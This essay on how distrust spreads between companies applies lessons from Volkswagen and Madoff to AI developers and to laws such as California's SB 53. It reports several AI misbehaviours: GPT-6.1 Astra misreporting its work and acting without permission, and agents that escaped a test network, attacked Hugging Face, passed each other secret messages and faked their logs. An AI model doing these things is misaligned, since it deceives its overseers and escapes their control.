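The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the study by Bachmann and colleagues put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion, for BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. BMW and Mercedes-Benz each sold roughly 350,000 cars a year in the United States at the time, so if the loss occurred within a year it was nearer 15%. The earlier version also identified two smaller effects. The other German companies lost sales as buyers turned away from diesel, but gained some from buyers who abandoned Volkswagen.

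These companies had benefited from their association with German engineering. Three of the researchers warn in INSEAD Knowledge that firms that share a national brand should plan for when it becomes a liability.

Some of the lost trust may have been deserved. In 2020 Daimler, which then made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its diesels also had illegal emissions software. Daimler denied the allegations. If they were true, buyers who became suspicious of Mercedes-Benz in 2015 because of another company's misconduct were right.

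### Investors who had lost nothing

Two studies of financial fraud found that it also affected people who had not been victims. *Corporate Scandals and Household Stock Market Participation* (Giannetti and Wang, 2014) found that when a corporate fraud came to light in an American state, households there reduced their shareholdings. They sold shares in honest companies too, even if they had never owned any in the fraudulent one.

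Fraud might come to light more often when the local economy is doing badly, and a bad economy would also make people sell shares. To separate the two effects, the researchers used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine the books closely. More fraud therefore came to light in states with many Andersen clients, for a reason unconnected with their economies. Households were seven percentage points more likely to leave the stock market altogether when this increase in discovered fraud was one standard deviation larger. In a later summary, Giannetti argues that neither the state of the local economy nor a higher risk of fraud at neighbouring companies is likely to explain the results.

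The researchers attribute the withdrawal to lost trust, but moral disapproval could produce the same behaviour. *The impact of international bribery on U.S. household stock investments* (2018) finds that households also left the market after companies in their state turned out to have paid bribes abroad, and suggests morality as the reason. A household might trust a company's accounts and still not want to own its shares. People who stop using an AI model because its developer pirated books may likewise have no doubts about the developer's safety tests.

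The other study used the fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm collapsed in December 2008. Charities, universities and wealthy individuals had disclosed investments of more than $20 billion with him, according to Gurun (2016), in *Trust Busting*. The country was in a financial crisis, so a general withdrawal of money from investment advisers would have been weak evidence that the fraud had damaged trust. But Madoff's victims were concentrated in particular places, partly because he found many of his clients among older, wealthy Jewish investors. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, could therefore compare communities that had many victims with those that had few.

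People in communities with more Madoff victims withdrew more money from advisers unconnected to him and put more into banks, and more of those advisers closed. The distrust seems to have spread through social networks, affecting people who heard about the fraud from a friend as well as its victims. A law firm's post, *Madoff Ponzi Scam Caused Investors to Pull $363B in Investments, Reports Study*, gives the total withdrawn as $363 billion.

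Clients withdrew less money from advisers who offered services that build trust, such as financial planning. In a 2016 draft, Gurun and colleagues also reported larger withdrawals from advisers who were in a position to steal from their clients. This distinction made sense because Madoff had kept his clients' money himself, which made it easy to take.

### Whether a start-up's fake AI taints a leading laboratory

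When a company loses trust through a scandal, the damage spreads to others that people group with it. Volkswagen's cheating hurt BMW, another German carmaker, much more than Toyota. If the public thinks of "AI companies" as one group, the conduct of a shopping app like Nate, which allegedly had people doing the work it credited to AI, could reduce trust in Anthropic somewhat. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues suggest that people group AIs together, at least when they have just read about one misbehaving.

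Investors in communities that Madoff had harmed made finer distinctions than that, apparently by asking whether another adviser could do the same thing to them. By that test, a start-up that fakes its AI gives people reason to doubt other companies' claims about what their AI can do, but little reason to doubt a frontier developer's claim that its test network is sealed, since nobody questions that OpenAI has real models. PWXL's false boast did not hurt PWXL itself, so a similar one is unlikely to do much harm to a company in a different business.

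Distrust caused by a failure at one frontier developer should spread more easily to the others, because they run similar tests on similar models and outsiders can see little of what any of them does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a reasonable person would have worried about Anthropic's tests too, and Anthropic's later admission about its own models showed that this worry was partly correct.

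### Whether one laboratory's failure helps its rivals

When one company has a scandal, its rivals can gain customers but also lose trust. Both probably happened to BMW in 2015, and the loss was much larger. No comparable study of AI companies exists.

Whether one company's failure helps or hurts its rivals probably depends on whether customers can see a difference between them. A business choosing a chatbot can easily try several, so if OpenAI's gives bad medical advice and Google's does not, Google may gain. But it cannot compare how well the two companies contain their most dangerous models, so a containment failure at one is more likely to make it doubt both.

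If spillover is the larger effect, each developer benefits from its rivals' honesty, but that does not give any of them enough reason to be honest itself. An AI company that makes a false safety claim would suffer only part of the harm from the distrust it caused, just as Volkswagen did not have to compensate BMW for BMW's lost sales.

### Why Volkswagen is the closest case, and where it differs

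Madoff stole money and the companies in the household study had deceived investors, whereas Volkswagen lied about a safety test. Regulators and buyers relied on a result the company had rigged, and the deception came out because researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A developer that published a false result in a system card would be doing much the same thing, but it could be harder to detect, because outsiders can rent a car but may not be able to get the model that the company tested.

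A somewhat similar AI case concerned performance rather than safety. In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one it released to the public. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions.

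Volkswagen also admitted the cheating within days and pleaded guilty in 2017, but most allegations against AI companies are still undecided. Kim's work suggests people forgive more while guilt is in doubt, so the German carmakers' losses are probably a poor guide to the effect of an unproven lawsuit.

A bigger difference is that people put at risk by an AI company may not be able to protect themselves by taking their business elsewhere. A driver who stopped trusting German cars could buy a Toyota, and a nervous investor could move money to a bank. Each of these studies measured trust by counting such moves. Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI's test network, so cancelling a subscription would not have protected it. Nor would it protect anyone who depends on a hospital or power company that an escaped model might attack.

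Volkswagen's pollution also harmed people who had never bought one of its cars. Buyers happened to share these people's interests because Volkswagen had sold the cars as clean diesels, and owners found that they had paid extra for a false claim and that their cars had lost value. OpenAI's customers lost nothing comparable when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and ChatGPT continued to work as well as before.

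## Actions and warnings that cost a company something

After a scandal, a careful AI company and a careless one can publish the same reassurance word for word. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they cost nothing to make, bind nobody and are hard to check. To stand out, the careful company has to send a costly signal, which is an action the careless one would find too expensive to copy. The standard example is the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of a job market in which employers cannot see how able an applicant is. In the model, a degree takes abler students less effort, so it can signal ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

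### When an act separates honest companies from dishonest ones

Let *G* be what a company gains if people believe it, *H* what an act costs an honest company, and *D* what the same act costs a dishonest one. The act separates the two if

*H* < *G* < *D*

The honest company then comes out ahead by acting, and a dishonest company that copied it would lose more than it gained.

An expensive action doesn't show that a company is honest if a dishonest company would also profit from taking it. If being believed is worth $100 million to an honest company and to a dishonest one, and each can win that trust by giving $50 million to a safety charity, both will give. The donation would distinguish them only if the dishonest company expected to be exposed soon and so had less to gain from being believed until then.

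A guarantee works better. In a hypothetical case, a developer that sells AI agents to banks promises to pay them a fixed sum if its safeguards fail within a year. Being believed is again worth $100 million to the developer. An honest developer has the safeguards it describes, which have a 2% chance of failing, while a dishonest one has skimped on them and faces a 30% chance.

| Promised payout | Expected cost to the honest developer | Expected cost to the dishonest developer | Who gains by promising |
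|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $4 million | $60 million | Both |
| $500 million | $10 million | $150 million | Only the honest one |
| $6 billion | $120 million | $1.8 billion | Neither |

Any payout between about $333 million and $5 billion would separate the two. The banks would also need a way to find out that the safeguards had failed, and the developer would need enough money to pay. A start-up with $20 million could promise $500 million and go bankrupt instead of paying.

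Real actions rarely separate careful companies from careless ones this neatly. Suppose 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones would take a certain action. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 70% confident that a company was careful should become about 90% confident after seeing it take that action.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On September 28, it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

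The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), which describes two ways in which the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always truthful with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned launch, after paying to train it. The model could finish hard tasks with less human help than the company's earlier ones. But OpenAI still had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it expected its next models to be more capable still, and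 it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a few weeks longer for a better model.

Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but they don't know how badly it did in the tests or what standard OpenAI had set. A sceptic could suspect that the model was a commercial disappointment and that OpenAI gave safety as a more flattering excuse. Comparing its test scores with GPT-6 Astra's would help to check this, especially if an outside tester had produced the scores.

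A company that cared only about sales might also have held back a deceptive model, since no business wants an agent that lies about whether it has paid an invoice. OpenAI was under pressure too, because California was investigating it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington the next day.

These explanations weaken the signal but don't eliminate it. A more careless company under the same pressure might have released the model and repaired it later, as OpenAI did with its overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Admitting that the model deceived people also gave rivals a statement they could quote to customers. However, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Journal* reported it, so it is unclear whether the company would have volunteered the reason.

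OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said that the company's stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The cancelled model supports that claim, but a list of planned and actual release dates would be stronger evidence.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

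Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How much the delay hurts Anthropic depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, said that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn to its own safety problems. Some of the delay may also serve Anthropic's own interests, since the company would suffer badly if someone stole its weights.

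Investors gave no clear sign that they thought the delay was expensive. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The article gives no reason for the rise, which may have had nothing to do with the delay.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

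The estimate concerns the delay's effect on the world, not its effect on Anthropic. A company can lose money by delaying without making anyone safer. The main benefit of Anthropic's delay, if there is one, will be better security and alignment, which an estimate of lost time does not measure.

Verification is the weakest part of this signal, because outsiders cannot see a training run that has not started. Another LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third reader thought faking one would sacrifice the company's reputation for little gain, although the temptation would grow in the last months before superintelligence. Both replies assume that *D* is large because a lie would come out, which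 depends on whether employees can safely speak up. Internal schedules written before the decision would be better evidence than guesses about Amodei's character, and evaluators working inside the company could check them.

Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this feeble. He had compared Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrects the lower speed to 85 km/h.

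Even so, the 14-day wait may gain more time than the delay to pretraining. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

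The wait would also be hard to check, because outsiders don't know which model an Anthropic researcher is using at a given time. Customers can confirm a paused product launch much more easily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also counts such pauses among the company's voluntary measures.

### What Moonshot took out

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled its failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

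The company probably lost little business. Security firms that attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses might miss the lost ability, but most customers want a model for other things. In December the model ranked first among models with public weights on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Moonshot's claim is easier to check than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model and see whether it scores about 81%. The 90.5% is harder to confirm because it presumably describes a version outsiders don't have. If that version had really scored 83%, Moonshot would have given up almost nothing.

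Here too, the motive may have been selfish. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, so Moonshot had good reason to reduce the risk of an embarrassing attack before release. The protection also may not last, because people who have the weights can try to teach the model the missing material.

### Whether warnings are a sales pitch

AI executives also warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Most companies avoid saying that about their products, so the warning looks credible because it seems to go against the company's interests. Critics reply that such warnings benefit the company, because saying that AI could end civilisation also implies that its product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors.

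Critics also suspect companies of using fear to get rules that suit them. Suppose a law required every developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to spend all of it. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by the newsletter writer saanyaojha, rejects the usual charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position or slow his competitors. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's warnings and support for regulation get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the companies they govern).

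Some of the warnings are too old to have been invented to sell ChatGPT or Grok. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015. OpenAI was founded that December. Their motives may have changed since.

Employees of competing companies have also jointly made similar warnings. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 people at frontier developers, including Ilya Sutskever, describes a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The statement seems unlikely to be a joint advertising campaign, since so many people at rival firms signed it. But signing required little sacrifice, and the statement asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI down, not to slow it down yet.

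Proposals that would bind the company making them are better evidence. Amodei wants the government to be able to block companies from training, releasing or internally using dangerous models. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A company that only wanted easy rules would more likely ask for one weak national law that overrode the states. Still, the proposals will place no burden on Anthropic until a legislature acts on them, and a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one.

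The condition for a costly signal helps explain why people disagree about warnings. Strict rules would cost a sincere company and an insincere one similar amounts of money, but the sincere company would also gain the protection it wanted from a rival's carelessness, so its net loss would be smaller. Warnings should therefore be more common among sincere companies if strict rules are likely to follow. If no rules follow and investors are impressed, insincere companies will warn too. Investors were evidently not deterred when Anthropic told them that AI might cause human extinction, since the company went on to raise $81 billion in November in the largest stock market debut on record.

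Many Americans suspect the companies' motives. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their industry. While 43% thought the proposals were primarily meant to benefit the companies and 9% primarily to protect the public, 15% thought both motives counted equally and 33% were unsure. Among adults under 30, 53% thought the proposals were primarily meant to benefit the companies.

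The survey question did not specify which proposals it meant. The self-interested answer also mentioned favouring established players and blocking competition, so no option exactly matched the view that the companies merely wanted good publicity. Doubting the companies' motives did not make people dismiss the danger. In the same survey, 85% were at least somewhat concerned that AI systems could act in ways humans can no longer control, and 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them. Many people apparently support requiring such reviews while distrusting the companies that ask for them.

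### The warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

The plaintiffs take the industry's warnings at face value, while critics of those warnings see them as a sales pitch. After citing the companies' talk of catastrophe, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They then quote the chief executives of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and a paper by Google DeepMind. The complaint even includes Mark Zuckerberg's mild remark that Meta must make sure "humanity maintains control over superintelligence."

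CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of knowingly creating a catastrophic danger. Knowledge is usually hard to prove, but the quotations are public statements by the companies' executives, and American courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it.

The warnings alone can't prove the plaintiffs' case. Amodei's 25% estimate is a forecast about the future of AI, not an admission that a particular Claude model is unlawful. The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. To support these claims, they also cite incidents, including an attempt by AI agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. They say that responding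 to the dangers has taken resources away from their other work. The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and the court has not decided the case.

Defenders of the companies can now cite a lawsuit when they argue that warnings hurt the companies that issue them. An executive who repeats a warning knows that a lawyer may quote it, which makes the next warning somewhat more credible. But only companies that speak up face this risk, which gives them a reason to say less, as does the states' use of OpenAI's old warnings.

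### When people disbelieve a true warning

Distrust protects people from false reassurance, but it also makes them slower to act on true warnings. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into a common hospital records system, and urges hospitals to install a patch immediately. Before hearing this, a hospital's head of IT thinks there is a 20% chance that the system has such a flaw.

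If she expects the developer to give this warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it is not, her belief that the danger is real should rise to about 69%. If she thinks the developer likes publicity and would give the warning 60% of the time when there is no danger, her belief should rise only to about 27%. She might then leave the repair until the next scheduled maintenance. The flaw is equally dangerous in both cases, and her patients could be harmed because the developer exaggerated about something else.

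Someone who doubts a developer's honesty has reason to discount some of its claims more than others. A developer that calls its own model safe profits if she believes it. A developer that withdraws a model and admits that it deceived users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, has less to gain from making that up. If the developer demonstrates the flaw it reports, its reputation hardly matters. But publishing a demonstration might show criminals how to break in, so until someone she trusts has examined the flaw in private, she may have little except the developer's record to judge the warning by.

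## Laws against false safety statements and protection for insiders

The hospital's head of IT would have better reason to believe a developer if a regulator could punish it for lying about danger. California has been able to punish such lies since January 2026 under SB 53. The law also requires developers to publish certain safety claims, so a company can break it by staying silent, whereas saying nothing about safety carries little risk under securities law.

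### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train the largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so developers use many thousands of chips at once. Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

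A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public may not see a weaker rule until a month after the company adopts it.

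When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

Other reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, through a confidential channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the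 police, within 24 hours.

| What the developer must produce | Which developers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large ones | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All, with more detail from large ones | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large ones | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All | State officials, who must send the Legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year from 2027 |

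The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or one that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Florida's allegations about ChatGPT and teenagers fall outside SB 53 because harm to children in separate conversations, even hundreds of them, would not be a single incident.

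### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a large developer writes in a system card that it tests its best hacking models on a network with no route to the internet, but a route exists. If competent engineers had searched for one and missed it, the exception would probably protect the company. If other staff had seen test agents visiting outside websites two weeks earlier, and the people who wrote the system card never asked them, the claim might be sincere but would hardly be reasonable.

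SB 53 is therefore stricter than ordinary fraud law, under which a careless but honest speaker is usually not liable. Its text also does not require the state to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. But SB 53 is more forgiving than consumer protection law, under which an honest and reasonable mistake can still be deceptive. It also does not define "materially", so a court may have to decide whether a false statement about a test network must matter to customers, investors or the state's own safety officials.

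A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to misleading statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and any failure by the developer to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

The attorney general might be able to pursue a smaller developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. In the caption of its November suit against OpenAI, California cites only the unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, and it does not mention SB 53 in the complaint's opening paragraphs, but it could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its unfair competition claim. For instance, the state alleges that OpenAI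 failed to comply with its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of the company's published framework.

### The attack that OpenAI did not have to report

The July attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of SB 53's incident reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the attack arguably did not count as a critical safety incident. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

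Arnold and Llerena thought each part of the fourth definition could be disputed, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About two weeks later, METR's independent report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

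That finding makes deception easier to prove than it was when Snow spoke. The state would still need to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the attack injured nobody. Arnold and Llerena object to this requirement because officials need incident reports to find out whether an incident shows increased risk. A report also only has to give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. An official could not tell from this how long the company took to notice the escape, or whether it had ignored earlier ones.

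Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If few incidents must be reported, a company that reports nothing may still be complying, so her remark is not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

### What California left out, and may put back

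SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required leading AI companies to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down. An early draft of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

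Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He had an interest in saying so, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress, but audits might at least have let someone outside OpenAI examine the test environment beforehand.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 and now wants to extend it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August the company asked the state to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. It is unclear whether the definition would have covered this, since taking over a website without touching confidential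 data might not qualify.

OpenAI's request carries more weight than a general call for regulation because it names a duty that the company's own conduct had shown to be missing. The request may also suit OpenAI, since stricter rules could hinder its competitors, a possibility Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) raises in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

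California may go further than OpenAI asked. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described recommendations for the state, instead of each company, to set minimum safety standards. The state would also receive reports of more kinds of incidents and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Most of these proposals would need new legislation.

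### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and resembles California's SB 53. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) explains that developers will have to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state confidential risk summaries. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Evidence may be easiest to preserve in the first day or two after a model escapes, so the shorter deadline could make a developer's account easier to check. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

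Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define a critical safety incident in the same way, so an attack like July's would raise the same doubt in each. They also criticise some state laws for limiting what officials can share. An Illinois agency might learn that an unreleased model had deceived its developer but be unable to tell the federal officials best placed to respond.

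The European Union has more power to check companies' claims itself. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test these models, and fine developers that break the rules or give it incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

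For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But much of what companies tell the Commission stays confidential, so the public may learn less from these powers than from a framework that California makes a company publish. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials could benefit from it.

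### Whether federal law will override the states

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

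The Trump administration still preferred self-regulation in the autumn of 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met Trump at the end of September and endorsed that approach, while Newsom was deciding which of California's new AI bills to sign. In early September, Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. SB 53 remains in force, and in November California was planning to strengthen it.

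If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, companies could still publish safety frameworks, but nobody could penalise them under SB 53 for ignoring one. Older laws against fraud and deceptive advertising might survive, depending on how Congress worded the statute.

### When two statements contradict each other

The new filings can also make the older laws more effective. A company might now describe the same risk to California's emergency agency, to investors and to customers. If the descriptions conflict, a lawyer can use one as evidence that another was false.

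Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, illustrate this with a case about self-driving cars. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact, and did not mention the dragging. But state and federal rules required it to report what had happened, and the full story came out after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued in December 2023. In March 2025 a judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and allowed key claims to proceed, because the differences were enough, at that stage, to support an allegation that the company had knowingly made false statements.

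The judge also distinguished between two phrases Cruise had used to describe its cars. "Fully driverless" was not actionable, because reasonable investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4", however, has a technical definition in an engineering standard, so the judge could test whether the cars met it. A court could similarly test an AI developer's claim that a model is "High" risk, or that it has prevented any "loss of control", if a law or the developer's own framework defines those terms.

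Suppose a developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services in April that its monitoring misses a third of its agents' forbidden actions, and in May its chief executive tells investors that the company monitors all its agents reliably. If an agent then causes a disaster and the share price falls, the April filing would give investors strong evidence that the company knew the May statement was misleading. Without the filing, they might have only the chief executive's word about what the company believed.

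Investors would first have to obtain the filing, and SB 53 exempts risk summaries and incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), even the legislators and governor who receive incident reports may get versions with alleged trade secrets removed. The exemption does not mention court orders, though, so a judge in an investor's lawsuit might be able to order the company to produce its copy.

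Connecticut's SB 5 could make it harder for executives to deny knowing about a danger. According to Pao and colleagues, it requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk.

Companies can reduce this exposure by making their claims more accurate or by making them vaguer, and only the first helps the public. Pao and colleagues recommend documenting the basis for every AI claim before making it and using terms consistently in all filings, which would tend to make the claims more accurate. But they also suggest watching for words such as "all" and "fully", and describe plain, non-technical language as the safer course. A company that follows this advice may replace "We monitor all agents at all times" with "We take monitoring seriously", which tells readers almost nothing.

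### Whether the law makes lying too expensive

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, every 26 minutes. If a false safety claim is worth $100 million to the company, and it sees a 10% chance that the state will catch and fine it, that penalty reduces its expected gain by only $100,000. The attorney general could allege several violations, but SB 53 does not specify how to count them. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to deter a large company that expects to profit from a lie. An investigation could still cost the company much more by giving investors or other states evidence for their own suits.

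Companies also write most of the rules that SB 53 enforces. The California Assembly explained in its analysis of the bill that developers have to describe "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The law therefore gives them a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. OpenAI's argument with a watchdog over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex centered on the same problem, because the company was interpreting a rule it had written itself.

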